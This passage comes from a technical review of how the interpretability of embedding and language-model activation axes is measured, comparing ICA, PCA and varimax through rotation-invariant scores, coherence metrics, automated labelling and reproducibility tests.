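| Average cosine, same embedding | none | heavy-tailed axes |
| Average cosine, second embedding | text for the second embedding | words used in similar contexts |
| Category overlap | category lists | familiar concepts on the lists |

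### A score that cannot distinguish rotations

Zobnin proposed a measure that uses every word instead of only the top ones. Let $W$ be the matrix of embeddings, each rescaled to length 1, with $W_i$ as its $i$-th row. The score of axis $k$ is

$$\mathrm{interp}_k = \sum_{i,j} W_{ik}W_{jk}\,(W_i\cdot W_j).$$

A pair of words raises the score if their dot product is positive and they lie on the same side of the axis, or if it is negative and they lie on opposite sides. The measure therefore takes both ends of the axis into account, so there is no need to choose one.

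The dot products $W_i \cdot W_j$ are the entries of $WW^\top$, so the double sum is a diagonal entry of a matrix product:

$$\mathrm{interp}_k = (W^\top W W^\top W)_{kk} = (C^2)_{kk}, \qquad C = W^\top W.$$

A rotation $Q$ replaces $W$ with $WQ$, and therefore $C$ with $Q^\top C Q$. Since $QQ^\top = I$, the square of the new matrix is $Q^\top C^2 Q$. The trace of a matrix, written $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of its diagonal entries, and it does not change when the first factor of a product moves to the end. The total score over all axes is then

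$$\operatorname{tr}(Q^\top C^2 Q) = \operatorname{tr}(C^2 QQ^\top) = \operatorname{tr}(C^2),$$

which does not depend on $Q$. Every rotation has the same total and so the same average.

A rotation can still move the score from one axis to another, and PCA moves as much as possible to the first axes. Let $v_1, \dots, v_d$ be the principal directions and $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ the corresponding eigenvalues of $C$, meaning that $Cv_j = \lambda_j v_j$. An axis in the direction of a unit vector $q$ scores

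$$q^\top C^2 q = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \lambda_j^2\,(v_j\cdot q)^2 .$$

The weights $(v_j \cdot q)^2$ add up to 1, so the score cannot exceed $\lambda_1^2$, and it reaches that value at $q = v_1$. For $m$ axes at right angles to each other, the combined weight on each $\lambda_j^2$ is at most 1 and all the weights add up to $m$. The largest possible total is therefore $\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_m^2$, which the first $m$ principal axes achieve. (Zobnin's paper prints the score of the first axis as $(q^\top C q)^2$. The correct expression is $|Cq|^2$, but both are largest at the same $q$.)

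On a principal axis, then, the score is $\lambda_k^2$. For centred data, $\lambda_k$ is the number of words times the variance of the axis, so the measure ranks principal axes by variance and adds no further evidence of meaning. Zobnin does not mention centring the embeddings. Without centring, an axis that separates nothing can score highest. This happens in the example with *cat*, *dog*, *car* and *bus* when all four embeddings have length 1. The "animals" and "vehicles" axes score 4.05 each. After the 45-degree rotation, the axis on which all four words have nearly the same value scores 4.93, and the one that separates animals from vehicles scores 3.17. The total is 8.10 before and after the rotation.

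Whitening removes even these differences between axes. For whitened data $Z$ with $n$ words, $Z^\top Z = nI$, and this stays true after any rotation. Putting $Z$ in place of $W$ gives

$$\mathrm{interp}_k = (nI \cdot nI)_{kk} = n^2$$

for every axis. With 50,000 words, each PCA, varimax, ICA or randomly rotated axis scores exactly 2.5 billion. If one rescales the whitened embeddings to length 1 first, as Zobnin's definition requires, single axes can differ again, but the averages for the three methods are still equal.

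The measure fails here because it depends on the embeddings only through $C$, whose entries are sums of products of two values from the same word. Whitening fixes the values of these sums, called second moments, so any score computed only from the second moments of all words is the same for PCA, varimax and ICA.

When the score uses only the top words, its total is no longer constant across rotations, because the order of the words on an axis depends on more than second moments. Zobnin computed the measure this way in his experiments, using the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on each axis. However, this makes the score very sensitive to heavy tails. If two top words of a whitened axis share the value $t$ and are otherwise unrelated, their dot product is about $t^2$ and they add about $t^4$ to the score. A pair at $t = 24$ therefore counts 1,296 times as much as a pair at $t = 4$. Using only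 the extreme words may thus give ICA a very large advantage, which it doesn't have when the formula includes all the words.

Şenel and colleagues (2017) describe the distance ratio as effectively proportional to Zobnin's measure. That can't be true of the full measure, which rotation doesn't change, because rotation alone changed the average distance ratio in Yamagiwa and colleagues' 2023 experiment. Zobnin left a comparison with human judgements to future work.

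### How well coherence predicts human judgement

The evidence that coherence scores track people's judgments comes from topic models. Lau and colleagues reused the topics and intrusion answers from Chang and colleagues' study. The topics came from nine models for each of two collections, Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, with about 900 topics per collection. Lau and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate the topics on a three-point scale, averaging 8.4 ratings per topic. The table gives Pearson correlations. NPMI uses a reference corpus from the same source as the topics, and similarity uses the Wikipedia contexts of the top words.

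| Comparison | Wikipedia topics | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| NPMI and ratings, averages of the nine models | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| NPMI and ratings, single topics | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Similarity and ratings, single topics | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| NPMI and intrusion, single topics | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Similarity and intrusion, single topics | 0.64 | 0.65 |

For single topics, both scores predict the average rating about as well as one human rater does (0.62 and 0.63). They do less well on intrusion, where two groups of judges agree at 0.74 and 0.77. Plain PMI is unreliable, with a correlation of 0.49 across the nine Wikipedia models.

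The study in the first row made NPMI the standard way to compare topic models, although each of its correlations is computed from only nine points. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues later examined 40 papers on neural topic models. All 40 claimed more coherent topics, but none had asked people to judge the topics. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues then had people judge topics from one classical and two neural models, each with 50 topics for Wikipedia and 50 for the *New York Times*. At least 15 people judged each topic in each task.

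D-VAE, one of the neural models, had clearly the highest NPMI. People did somewhat better at finding intruders in its topics, but they gave higher ratings to the classical model. Across individual topics, the rank correlation between NPMI and human scores was between 0.17 and 0.48, depending on the task and the reference corpus, well below the earlier figures. One likely reason is that Hoyle and colleagues chose the version of each model with the highest NPMI. This left few bad topics, and correlations tend to shrink when all the topics are fairly good.

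Their most useful result for comparing methods is an estimate of false alarms. They repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics, treated them as the output of two models, and checked whether the human scores also differed significantly when the automatic scores did. They did not for 31% to 48% of the significant differences in NPMI, and for 19% to 45% of those in $C_v$, a related score that uses a window of 110 words.

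Automatic scores and human ratings disagree partly because some topics contain obscure words. People said they knew the words in over 90% of cases for the other two models but only 70% for D-VAE, and topics with higher automatic scores tended to have less familiar words (correlation −0.29). A list of stock-market abbreviations beginning *inc, 6mo, earns, otc* had an NPMI of 0.56 and an average rating of 1.6 out of 3, while the topic *medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured, patients* had an NPMI of only 0.13 and a rating of 2.8. Removing the answers of people who did not know the words improved D-VAE's results, but the automatic scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

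Researchers still rely on these scores. *vMF Sentence LDA* (2026), which presents a new topic model, calls automated coherence an imperfect proxy for human judgement and repeats its main comparison using NPMI as a second measure. This makes the result less dependent on one formula, but two scores based on the same co-occurrence counts can share a bias.

### Applying coherence to the axes of embeddings

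Unlike a topic, which has a single list of top words, an embedding axis has one at each end. Pooling the top five words from each end would give 45 pairs, 25 of which join words from opposite ends. Suppose pairs within a readable end score $s$ on average and all others score 0. An axis with one readable end then scores $0.22s$ and an axis with two scores $0.44s$, which would penalise the one-sided axes that ICA tends to produce. Scoring each end separately, as Musil and Mareček do when they define extreme words, avoids this.

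The values on an embedding axis are also not probabilities, unlike the word weights in a topic model. A topic's top words are frequent within it, so a reference corpus usually contains enough examples to count. The top word on an axis may be a name that occurs a few dozen times, and then the axis's NPMI can depend on a single sentence. Comparing rotations on the same list of fairly common words limits the problem, as long as the researcher also reports how frequent each method's top words are.

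Embeddings are also closely related to PMI. Hoyle and colleagues point out that some ways of training embeddings amount to compressing a table of PMI values. If the reference corpus is also the training text, a high NPMI may only mean that the axis has collected words the embedding had already placed together. Counting co-occurrences in a different corpus makes the check more independent.

No published study appears to have applied co-occurrence coherence to ICA, PCA and varimax axes of the same embedding. The closest work treats the methods separately. *S^3* (2024) uses ICA on document embeddings to find topics, and *tmfast fits topic models fast* (2023) interprets PCA followed by varimax as a topic model of word counts. In 2024, Yamagiwa and colleagues compared ICA with PCA, but they used a distance-based intrusion score, which uses no outside text.

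The missing comparison would be valuable because NPMI depends only on which words are at the top of an axis, not on how large their values are. Shuffling the values within each column would leave the tails just as heavy, but NPMI would fall to the level of random words. If ICA led on NPMI, heavy tails would therefore be a less plausible direct explanation than they are for its lead on the distance ratio. The lead could still come partly from narrow subjects, which NPMI tends to overrate. Based on Hoyle and colleagues' figures, a small lead would also need confirmation from human judges, even if it were statistically significant.

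## Scoring axes by automated labels

Intruder tests and coherence scores show whether the top words of an axis belong together, but someone still has to work out what the words have in common. In automated labelling, a language model does this by reading examples with high values on the axis and writing a short label, such as "legal terms and court case references". A second model then uses the label to predict the axis's values on other examples, and the accuracy of its predictions is the score.

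Researchers mostly apply the method to activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a language model. These are embeddings that depend on the preceding words. The activations compared below come mainly from the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its result. A token activates an axis if its value on that axis is large.

### Writing a label and testing it

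Steven Bills and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2023 to explain single neurons. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used it to compare several kinds of axes, including ICA and PCA. For each axis they took four steps:

1. They recorded the axis's value on every token in 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
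2. They gave GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest values and asked it to suggest what activates the axis.
3. They gave GPT-3.5 the resulting label and ten other fragments, five with high values and five chosen at random, and asked it to predict the value on every token.
4. They correlated the predicted values with the real ones.

This scoring rule, called simulation, takes a lot of compute because the judge must make a prediction for each of 640 tokens. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses two rules that take less compute, both proposed by Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues in 2024. In detection, the judge decides which passages contain a token that activates the axis. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate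 the axis.

Both rules usually give a score called AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the judge rates a random activating example above a random non-activating one. Random guessing scores 0.5. If the judge only answers yes or no, the AUC is the average of the share of activating examples it accepts and the share of non-activating examples it rejects.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, have a model rate how well a feature's label fits each text that activates the feature. The scale runs from 0, if the label is irrelevant to the text, to 3, if it cleanly identifies the activating words. These ratings measure whether the described concept is present when the feature is active, but they can't reveal texts that fit the label and fail to activate the feature.

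### Why extreme examples inflate the score

Suppose an axis has the label "animals", and the judge predicts 10 for every animal and 0 for everything else. The first five words below score highest on the axis, and the other five are a random sample.

| | dog | cat | horse | cow | pig | goat | table | Paris | seven | green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real value | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
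| Prediction | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all ten words, the correlation is 0.83. Across the five random words it is only 0.35, because *table* has a higher value than *goat*. Replacing the random words with five non-animals whose values are all 0 would raise the correlation to 0.99. The axis and the label are the same in all three cases. The high scores show only that the label separates the top of the axis from the rest.

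Cunningham and colleagues repeated their test using only random fragments. The scores were much lower, although the features they proposed still beat the alternatives, especially in the early layers. But random samples can miss rare responses. If an axis responds strongly to one token in 10,000, a random sample of 640 tokens has only about a 6% chance of containing a strong response, and without one the correlation mostly measures noise. A better test would use a much larger random sample, or draw examples from every range of values and weight each range by how common it is.

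### ICA and PCA in a small language model

Cunningham and colleagues were mainly interested in sparse autoencoders, which set most of their features to zero for any given token. A sparse autoencoder can have many more features than the activations have dimensions, so it is not a rotation and serves here only as a comparison.

The comparison covered 150 features or axes per method at each layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. Sparse autoencoder features had the highest average scores in the early layers. In layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA components, and in the final layer they offered little improvement. ICA was the best of the alternatives, which also included PCA, random directions and the model's original axes. The original axes were no more interpretable than random directions.

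Individual neurons are a separate case because they belong to the layers that compute updates to the residual stream. In those layers, the autoencoders learned many features that were easier to interpret than the neurons, but also many that never activated.

ICA did this well despite being fitted on less data. It converged so slowly that Cunningham and colleagues fitted it on about 4 million residual-stream activations, while PCA used the same amount of data as the autoencoders, 5 to 50 million activations. The signs of the ICA axes may also have lowered its score. Cunningham and colleagues replaced negative values with zeros for random directions and the original axes, but in describing the comparison they do not mention flipping ICA components so that the longer tail is positive. Without that step, GPT-4 would have labelled about half of the components from their less informative end.

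The study also gives some evidence on why ICA did well. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their autoencoder features had a correlation with the kurtosis of each feature's values of 0.24 according to their text and 0.15 according to their table, compared with 0.02 for variance. This favours ICA's criterion over PCA's, but even a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the differences in score.

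### Fitting ICA to current models

In *ICA Lens* (June 2026), Liu and Han argue that studies like this one underrated ICA because standard software handles activations badly. They fitted ICA separately to each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million token positions, and changed the usual method in three ways.

Liu and Han first divided every activation by its length, before centring and whitening, because a few tokens have extremely long activations that can otherwise dominate the fit. They also relaxed the stopping rule. FastICA normally counts as converged only when every component has stopped changing, so a few unstable components can make a whole layer fail. Liu and Han accepted a layer if 95% of its components had converged, and flagged the rest as unstable. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

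With the standard method, only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers converged. Dividing by length raised this to 8, and the relaxed rule raised it to 10. With these changes, some layers have fewer components than dimensions, so a comparison with PCA should use the same number of axes for both.

The components are much more heavy-tailed than random directions, as expected, and also more heavy-tailed than the features of published sparse autoencoders. Liu and Han link heavy tails to local patterns by measuring how much text a component needs. They cut the passage down to the activating token, then restored the preceding tokens one at a time until the component was again among the 15 strongest, with its original sign. Components with higher kurtosis needed less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models.

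### What the human labels show

Human annotators, not language models, wrote the labels in *ICA Lens* and rated their confidence in each one. They labelled 50 randomly chosen components per model, excluding unstable ones.

| Model | High | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The annotators were highly confident about 127 of the 150 components, or 85%. Of the 143 components they sorted by type, 98 have a simple pattern, responding to a word, a short phrase or a surface form such as an initial letter. Others respond to a broader context. One component in GPT-2 scores 21.5 on a sentence about when to fight a dragon in a video game, but only 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner.

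A second annotator then checked the 127 confident labels by writing pairs of sentences like these. The check fully supported 121 labels and partly supported the other 6. This is strong evidence that the labels describe real patterns, though the second annotator could see the original labels and so did not arrive at the meanings independently.

However, the 85% figure has no baseline, because nobody labelled PCA axes or random directions by the same procedure. Annotators could revise a label until it passed their tests, so a patient annotator might also find acceptable labels for many other directions. They labelled only the end of each component with the strongest response, so the figure doesn't cover the other end.

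Liu and Han do compare ICA with PCA in another test, sparse probing. It selects the $k$ axes that best separate texts on one subject, such as world news, from other texts, and trains a simple classifier on those axes alone. A linear classifier using every axis would do equally well on any rotation of the same data, so the test distinguishes between rotations only when $k$ is small. ICA consistently beat PCA and was competitive with published sparse autoencoders. The test treated the two ends of each axis as separate features, so arbitrary signs did not put either method at a disadvantage.

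In a further test, Liu and Han removed the features most closely associated with a subject and measured whether this also affected classifiers for other subjects. ICA did better than the autoencoders when a small or moderate number of features were removed, but the autoencoders matched or outperformed it when many were removed. Liu and Han advise against relying on this test alone, because its results can depend on its settings. Both tests measure how well an axis isolates a subject, which is related to readability but doesn't require anyone to understand the axis.

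Neither Liu and Han nor Cunningham and colleagues include varimax, so their results leave the same question open as Musil and Mareček's intruder tests.

### When a good score is misleading

A label can be too broad and still score well. Suppose an axis responds to words about money and its label is "nouns". A judge would accept all the activating words. If 30% of the random comparison words are nouns, the judge would reject the other 70%, so the AUC would be (1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.85. If all the comparison words were nouns about other subjects, the judge would accept them too, and the AUC would fall to 0.5.

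In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) make the same criticism of labels written from top examples, calling them broad summaries of the surrounding text. For example, one of Cunningham and colleagues' features activates on apostrophes before a possessive *s*, another on those in words like *I'll*, and a third on those in words like *don't*. The label "apostrophes" fits all three, and testing it on random text would hardly show the difference. Comparison examples should therefore be close to the label without activating the axis, like the sentence about leaving before dinner.

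The labeller and the judge can also make the same mistake. Heap and colleagues use the same Llama model for both roles, and even different language models learn from similar text. Liu and Han found a possible example among public autoencoder labels. A feature labelled as responding to encouragement scored 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who was passionate about books, travel, beauty and cheese. The score fell to 77 when the woman was changed to a man, and to 41 when the sentence described a man who loved cars, football and video games. Liu and Han conclude that the feature has more to do with gender than with encouragement. A judge shown only warm descriptions of women could easily find that the original label fits, so the label could get a high score even if it was wrong. Having people judge a sample of the labels and changing one detail of a sentence at a time would both help.

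Axes with two meaningful ends have a different disadvantage. Suppose a share $p$ of tokens have the value $t$, an equal share have the value $-t$, and the rest are at zero. If the label describes the positive end perfectly and the judge predicts zero for everything else, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(1-p)}},$$

or about 0.71 when $p$ is small. It would be 1 if the researcher set the negative values to zero before scoring. ICA components in word embeddings tend to have one readable end, while the leading PCA axes often have two, so scoring signed values against a one-sided label can make PCA look worse than it is. Writing and scoring a label for each end separately removes this bias.

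Like the distance ratio, simulation favours heavy-tailed axes. A rough calculation based on Cunningham and colleagues' sampling shows by how much. Suppose each of the five high fragments contains one token with the value $t$, and all the other tokens have values with mean 0 and variance 1. These five tokens are a share $p = 5/640$ of the sample. If the judge identifies exactly these tokens and predicts the same low value for all the others, the correlation is

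$$r = \sqrt{\frac{pt^2}{pt^2+1}}.$$

On an axis with a normal distribution, the highest of the 3.2 million tokens lie roughly 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a score of 0.37. On a heavy-tailed axis with $t = 30$, the score is 0.94, even though the label identifies the top tokens equally well in both cases. Part of ICA's advantage over PCA in a simulation test could therefore come from heavier tails. Detection avoids this direct effect because it ignores how large a value is once a passage counts as activating, but it still favors narrow patterns that are easy to describe.

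### How much the score depends on the procedure

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how choices at each of these steps affect the scores of sparse autoencoder features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between features. The closer this is to 1, the better features keep their scores when the procedure changes. The table gives Pythia first and Apertus second.

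| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the same label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The first row is the most worrying, because the ten best features in one draw of examples had little or no reliable overlap with the ten best in the next draw from the same texts. Some of the variation in the second row may be real, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But the scores also changed between two similar collections of general web text.

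Average scores were much steadier, with the mean detection score on Pythia staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. An average over several hundred ICA axes can therefore be informative even if the score of each axis is not, provided that PCA and varimax axes are scored by the same procedure. Comparing an ICA score from one paper with a PCA score from another would be much less reliable. In van der Ben and colleagues' data, the choices they tested accounted together for more of the variation than the type of autoencoder did, under every scoring rule.

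They also found that labels written under different conditions kept similar meanings even when their scores changed substantially. Checking that two runs produce similar labels therefore can't replace repeating the scoring.

### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues asked whether a high score shows that a language model has learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random parameters. One version kept the trained token embeddings, while two others had random embeddings too. As a negative control, they gave the trained model a new random embedding for every occurrence of a token, so that the same token no longer had a consistent representation.

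On the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the negative control scored close to chance. The two versions' scores differed more in small models. Heap and colleagues saw similar results with detection, which matters because van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing unreliable. They scored 100 features per autoencoder, so their conclusion is about averages, not individual features.

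The trained and randomised models also produced different kinds of labels. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over tokens. Features in the randomised models tended to respond to one token or a few, while the spread grew in later layers of the trained model, which suggests more abstract features. The scores did not reflect this difference because a label such as "the word *after*" makes a feature's activation easy to predict in either kind of model.

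Earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random models. Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that automated scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that the first result fits their own finding of a wider gap in small models. They regard chess as a special case, because an important idea in chess need not be rare, whereas most words and concepts in language are. They claim only that average label scores cannot prove that autoencoders learn something from trained models.

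One explanation they consider is that random layers preserve structure already present in the text. For ICA, this is exactly true if the layer only multiplies centred embeddings $X$ by a random invertible matrix $W$. The whitened versions of $X$ and $XW$ then differ only by a rotation, so ICA finds the same components in both, and their labels and scores would be the same even though the layer has learned nothing. Real transformers also combine information from different tokens and apply nonlinear functions, so the argument doesn't carry over exactly.

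Heap and colleagues tested only autoencoders, and ICA might behave differently. Their autoencoders had 64 features per dimension, or 32,768 for a model with 512 dimensions, enough to give many tokens their own feature. ICA would have at most 512 components for all the tokens. Running the same control on ICA and PCA would show whether their labels depend on what the model has learned. Testing whether ICA's choice of axes matters would require a different comparison, with random rotations of the same activations.

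### Testing activations without labels

A low score can mean that an axis has no clear meaning or that the labeller failed to describe it. Cunningham and colleagues note that language models sometimes miss patterns involving the previous or next token. Paulo and Belrose avoid this problem by using an intruder test, which needs no label. The judge only has to find the one passage in five that doesn't activate the feature. They count a feature as interpretable if people can grasp it well enough to do this, even if they can't put the pattern into words.

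Paulo and Belrose highlighted the activating tokens in the other passages and about as many random tokens in the intruder, so that the highlighting wouldn't give the answer away. They chose intruders that activate other features, just as the word tests used intruders that stand out on other axes. People found more than 80% of the intruders for a third of the features, and fewer than 30% for about one in seven.

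They also tested whether a feature means the same thing at different strengths. All five passages now activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different tenth of the feature's activation range. When four passages came from the highest tenth and the intruder from the lowest, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time, well above the 20% expected by chance. When the arrangement was reversed, it succeeded only about 13% of the time. The model can therefore often recognise a difference between strong and weak activations, so a label written from the strongest examples may not describe the rest.

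A version that needs less compute replaces the judge with a small model that turns each passage into an embedding, then checks whether activating passages are closer to each other than to the rest. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human intruder scores, far below the correlation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the small model gives too little weight to the highlighted tokens.

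Paulo and Belrose tested only sparse autoencoder features, which are exactly zero on most tokens. Values on ICA, PCA and varimax axes are almost never exactly zero, so a researcher who adapts the test has to decide which values count as non-activating. A fixed cut-off, such as half a standard deviation from the mean, would include most tokens on a heavy-tailed axis but only 38% on an axis with a normal distribution. Drawing intruders from the middle half of the values on every axis would make the comparison between rotations fairer.

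## Checking that the result repeats

Published scores for sets of axes usually come from one embedding, one fit of each method and one group of judges. Changing any of these changes the scores, and a researcher needs to know by how much before treating a gap between ICA and varimax as a finding. The table below lists the sources of variation in the fitting of the axes, the embedding and its training text, and the test.

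| Source of variation | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| Random start of ICA | Some axes have no counterpart in a second run on the same data |
| Unfinished optimisation | Scores keep rising when the search runs longer |
| Retraining the embedding | Axes change although similarities between words barely do |
| Corpus and vocabulary | Whole topics appear or disappear among the axes |
| Random intruders | The average moves between draws while the axes stay fixed |
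| The judge | People or models disagree about the same questions |

PCA has no random start, so on the same data it returns the same axes every time, apart from their signs.

### Running ICA twice on the same data

FastICA starts from a random rotation and improves it step by step, so two runs can produce different components. Musil and Mareček ran it twice on the same word2vec embeddings and correlated every component of the first run with every component of the second. Most components had one strongly correlated match in the other run. Components that their annotator had been able to name nearly always had a match, while unnamed components generally did not.

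These correlations are easier to read with some algebra. Both runs rotate the same whitened data $Z$, giving $Y_1 = ZR_1$ and $Y_2 = ZR_2$, so the matrix of correlations between them is

$$\frac{Y_1^\top Y_2}{n} = R_1^\top R_2 .$$

The matrix of correlations between the components of two runs is orthogonal, so the squared correlations of any one component with all the components of the other run add up to 1. If its best match has a correlation of 0.9, that match accounts for 0.81 of the total, leaving 0.19 for the other 511 components. Two unrelated rotations in 512 dimensions would typically give a best match of about 0.14.

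The same algebra applies to the 119 components for which the annotator found no meaning at either end. If the other 393 recurred exactly, those 119 would have to span the same 119-dimensional space in both runs, and only their directions within it could differ. If those directions were random, their best matches would be around 0.25. ICA would then be dividing the same leftover space arbitrarily in each run, which fits Musil and Mareček's view that these components are noise.

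They first concluded that "only some" of the components represent features of words, and in a later version that most do. The annotation supports the later wording, since it found such features in 393 of the 512 components (77%). Their intruder test with human judges suggests a smaller majority, with about 276 readable ends after a correction for guessing, or 54% of the axes if no axis has two readable ends.

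Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) applied a stricter test in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*. They ran ICA ten times on 300-dimensional fastText embeddings of 50,000 words, separately for English, Japanese and Chinese. They then used the Icasso procedure to group each language's 3,000 components into 300 clusters by absolute correlation. A cluster's quality index is the average correlation among its members minus their average correlation with all other components, so an axis that appears in every run scores close to 1.

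The index exceeded 0.8 for 118 clusters in English (39% of the axes), 104 in Chinese (35%) and 64 in Japanese (21%). These shares are well below what one might expect from Musil and Mareček's two runs, but the results don't necessarily conflict, because the embeddings, the software and the threshold all differ. As printed, the index also includes each component's correlation of 1 with itself, so a cluster containing a single component would score about 0.95. Anyone using it should therefore check that a high-scoring cluster has components from most of the runs.

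Heavier tails alone do not seem to make axes stable. In embeddings from the same fastText family, Yamagiwa and colleagues found a median excess kurtosis of 21 for Japanese and 12 for Chinese, yet Chinese had many more stable clusters.

### Stopping the search too early

Two runs can also differ because both stopped before converging. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured the distance ratio of their ICA axes after different numbers of iterations.

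| Axes | Distance ratio |
|---|---|
| Varimax | 1.26 |
| ICA, 100 iterations | 1.42 |
| ICA, 200 iterations | 1.47 |
| ICA, 1,000 iterations | 1.52 |
| ICA, 10,000 iterations | 1.55 |

They conclude that the number of iterations had no significant effect. This holds for the claim that ICA beats varimax, since ICA is ahead even in the shortest run. But its lead grows from 0.16 to 0.29, so nearly half of it appears only after the first 100 iterations. Their main comparison gives 1.57 for ICA, compared with 1.55 here, although the stated settings are the same. Differences in the second decimal therefore mean little.

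Varimax has only one entry in the table. If its search stopped at a stage like the one ICA's had reached after 100 iterations, its score might have risen by a similar amount with more time, but the published settings don't show whether it did. Quartimax, parsimax and factor parsimony also scored 1.26, but this agreement doesn't show that the search had finished. On whitened data the four criteria differ only by a constant, so they have the same slope at every rotation. A search that follows the slope from the same starting point can therefore take the same path for all four and stop at the same point before finishing.

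The remedy is to test varimax in the same way, running it for 100, 200, 1,000 and 10,000 iterations from several random starts. If the sum of fourth powers and the distance ratio both level off, and the starts give similar results, then 1.26 is a fair score for varimax.

### Training the embedding again

Rerunning ICA on one matrix can't show whether the axes reflect the language or just one training run. Zobnin tested this for PCA by training two 100-dimensional fastText models on Russian Wikipedia with the same settings. He collected the top 50 and bottom 50 words of every axis, then paired the axes of the two models, starting with the pair that shared the most words.

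The overlap was small on the raw axes and much larger on the leading principal components, which stayed in nearly the same order. Many of these components had recognisable subjects, such as surnames, foreign words or characters from fairy tales. The later components did not reappear after retraining because their variances were almost equal.

When two principal components have nearly equal variances, a small change in the data or embedding can turn their axes a lot. Suppose the variances are 2 and 1, and retraining introduces a covariance of 0.01 between the components. The principal axes then turn by about 0.6 degrees. If the variances are 1.01 and 1.00, the same covariance turns the axes by about 32 degrees, and their top words may change completely. ICA does not rely on differences in variance, so it could in principle recover axes that PCA loses.

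The best evidence that the result repeats comes from comparing languages, a harder test than retraining because the texts differ too. Yamagiwa and colleagues fitted ICA and PCA to each language separately and matched the axes by correlating the values of translated words. The correlations were clearly higher for ICA than for PCA. In a translation test from English into five languages, the correct word ranked first 19.5% of the time with ICA and 0.9% with PCA. A method that learned the mapping from translation pairs reached 84.7%, so the ICA axes agree only partly across languages.

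ICA still scored 18.6% when the test was repeated after applying a different random rotation and rescaling to each embedding. This is expected, because ICA finds the same components after any such change.

Li and colleagues added a significance test to this kind of comparison. They took the components at the centres of the 118 best clusters in each of English, Japanese and Chinese, and grouped those whose values on translated words were too similar to be independent. They found 47 groups, containing 120 of the 354 components. Of these, 26 covered all three languages, 10 joined Japanese and Chinese, 7 joined English and Japanese, and 4 joined Chinese and English. The shared subjects included fishing, religion, film, mathematics and the army.

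Two details weaken the result. Only 64 Japanese clusters had passed the threshold of 0.8, so ICA did not reliably reproduce 54 of the Japanese components. Also, with thousands of words, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant. A correlation of about 0.15 met the stricter of the two criteria, although two axes with that correlation share only about 2% of their variance.

Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the matched axes had the same meaning. Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far the judges agreed with each other, was 0.364. Li and colleagues read this as fair agreement between the axes and human judgement, but kappa would be just as high if the judges had agreed that most of the matches were bad. The agreement expected by chance was 0.531, which for a yes-or-no question implies that the judges gave one of the answers about 62% of the time. We can't tell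 from the published figures which answer that was.

### Changing the corpus or the vocabulary

Some axes should change when the training text changes. Of the 378 components that Musil and Mareček's annotator could name at only one end, 35 concerned sports, 28 numbers and 26 countries, roughly what one would expect from a corpus of news. When Musil and Mareček trained embeddings on passages from fiction, they found an axis for sounds (*rumble, booming, roar, wail*) and another for animals. A method could score higher on one corpus just because its axes there are about familiar subjects.

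A comparison should therefore fit every method to at least two corpora. It should also vary the vocabulary size. Fitting the axes to the 20,000 most frequent words and again to the 50,000 most frequent shows whether a method's advantage depends on rare names, which can form tight groups that mean little to a judge.

### An axis can recur without being readable

PCA is the simplest counterexample. It gives the same axes every time it is run on a fixed matrix, yet GPT-3.5 found the intruder on only 27% of the ends of those axes. Any fixed rule is stable in this way, including one that picks bad axes.

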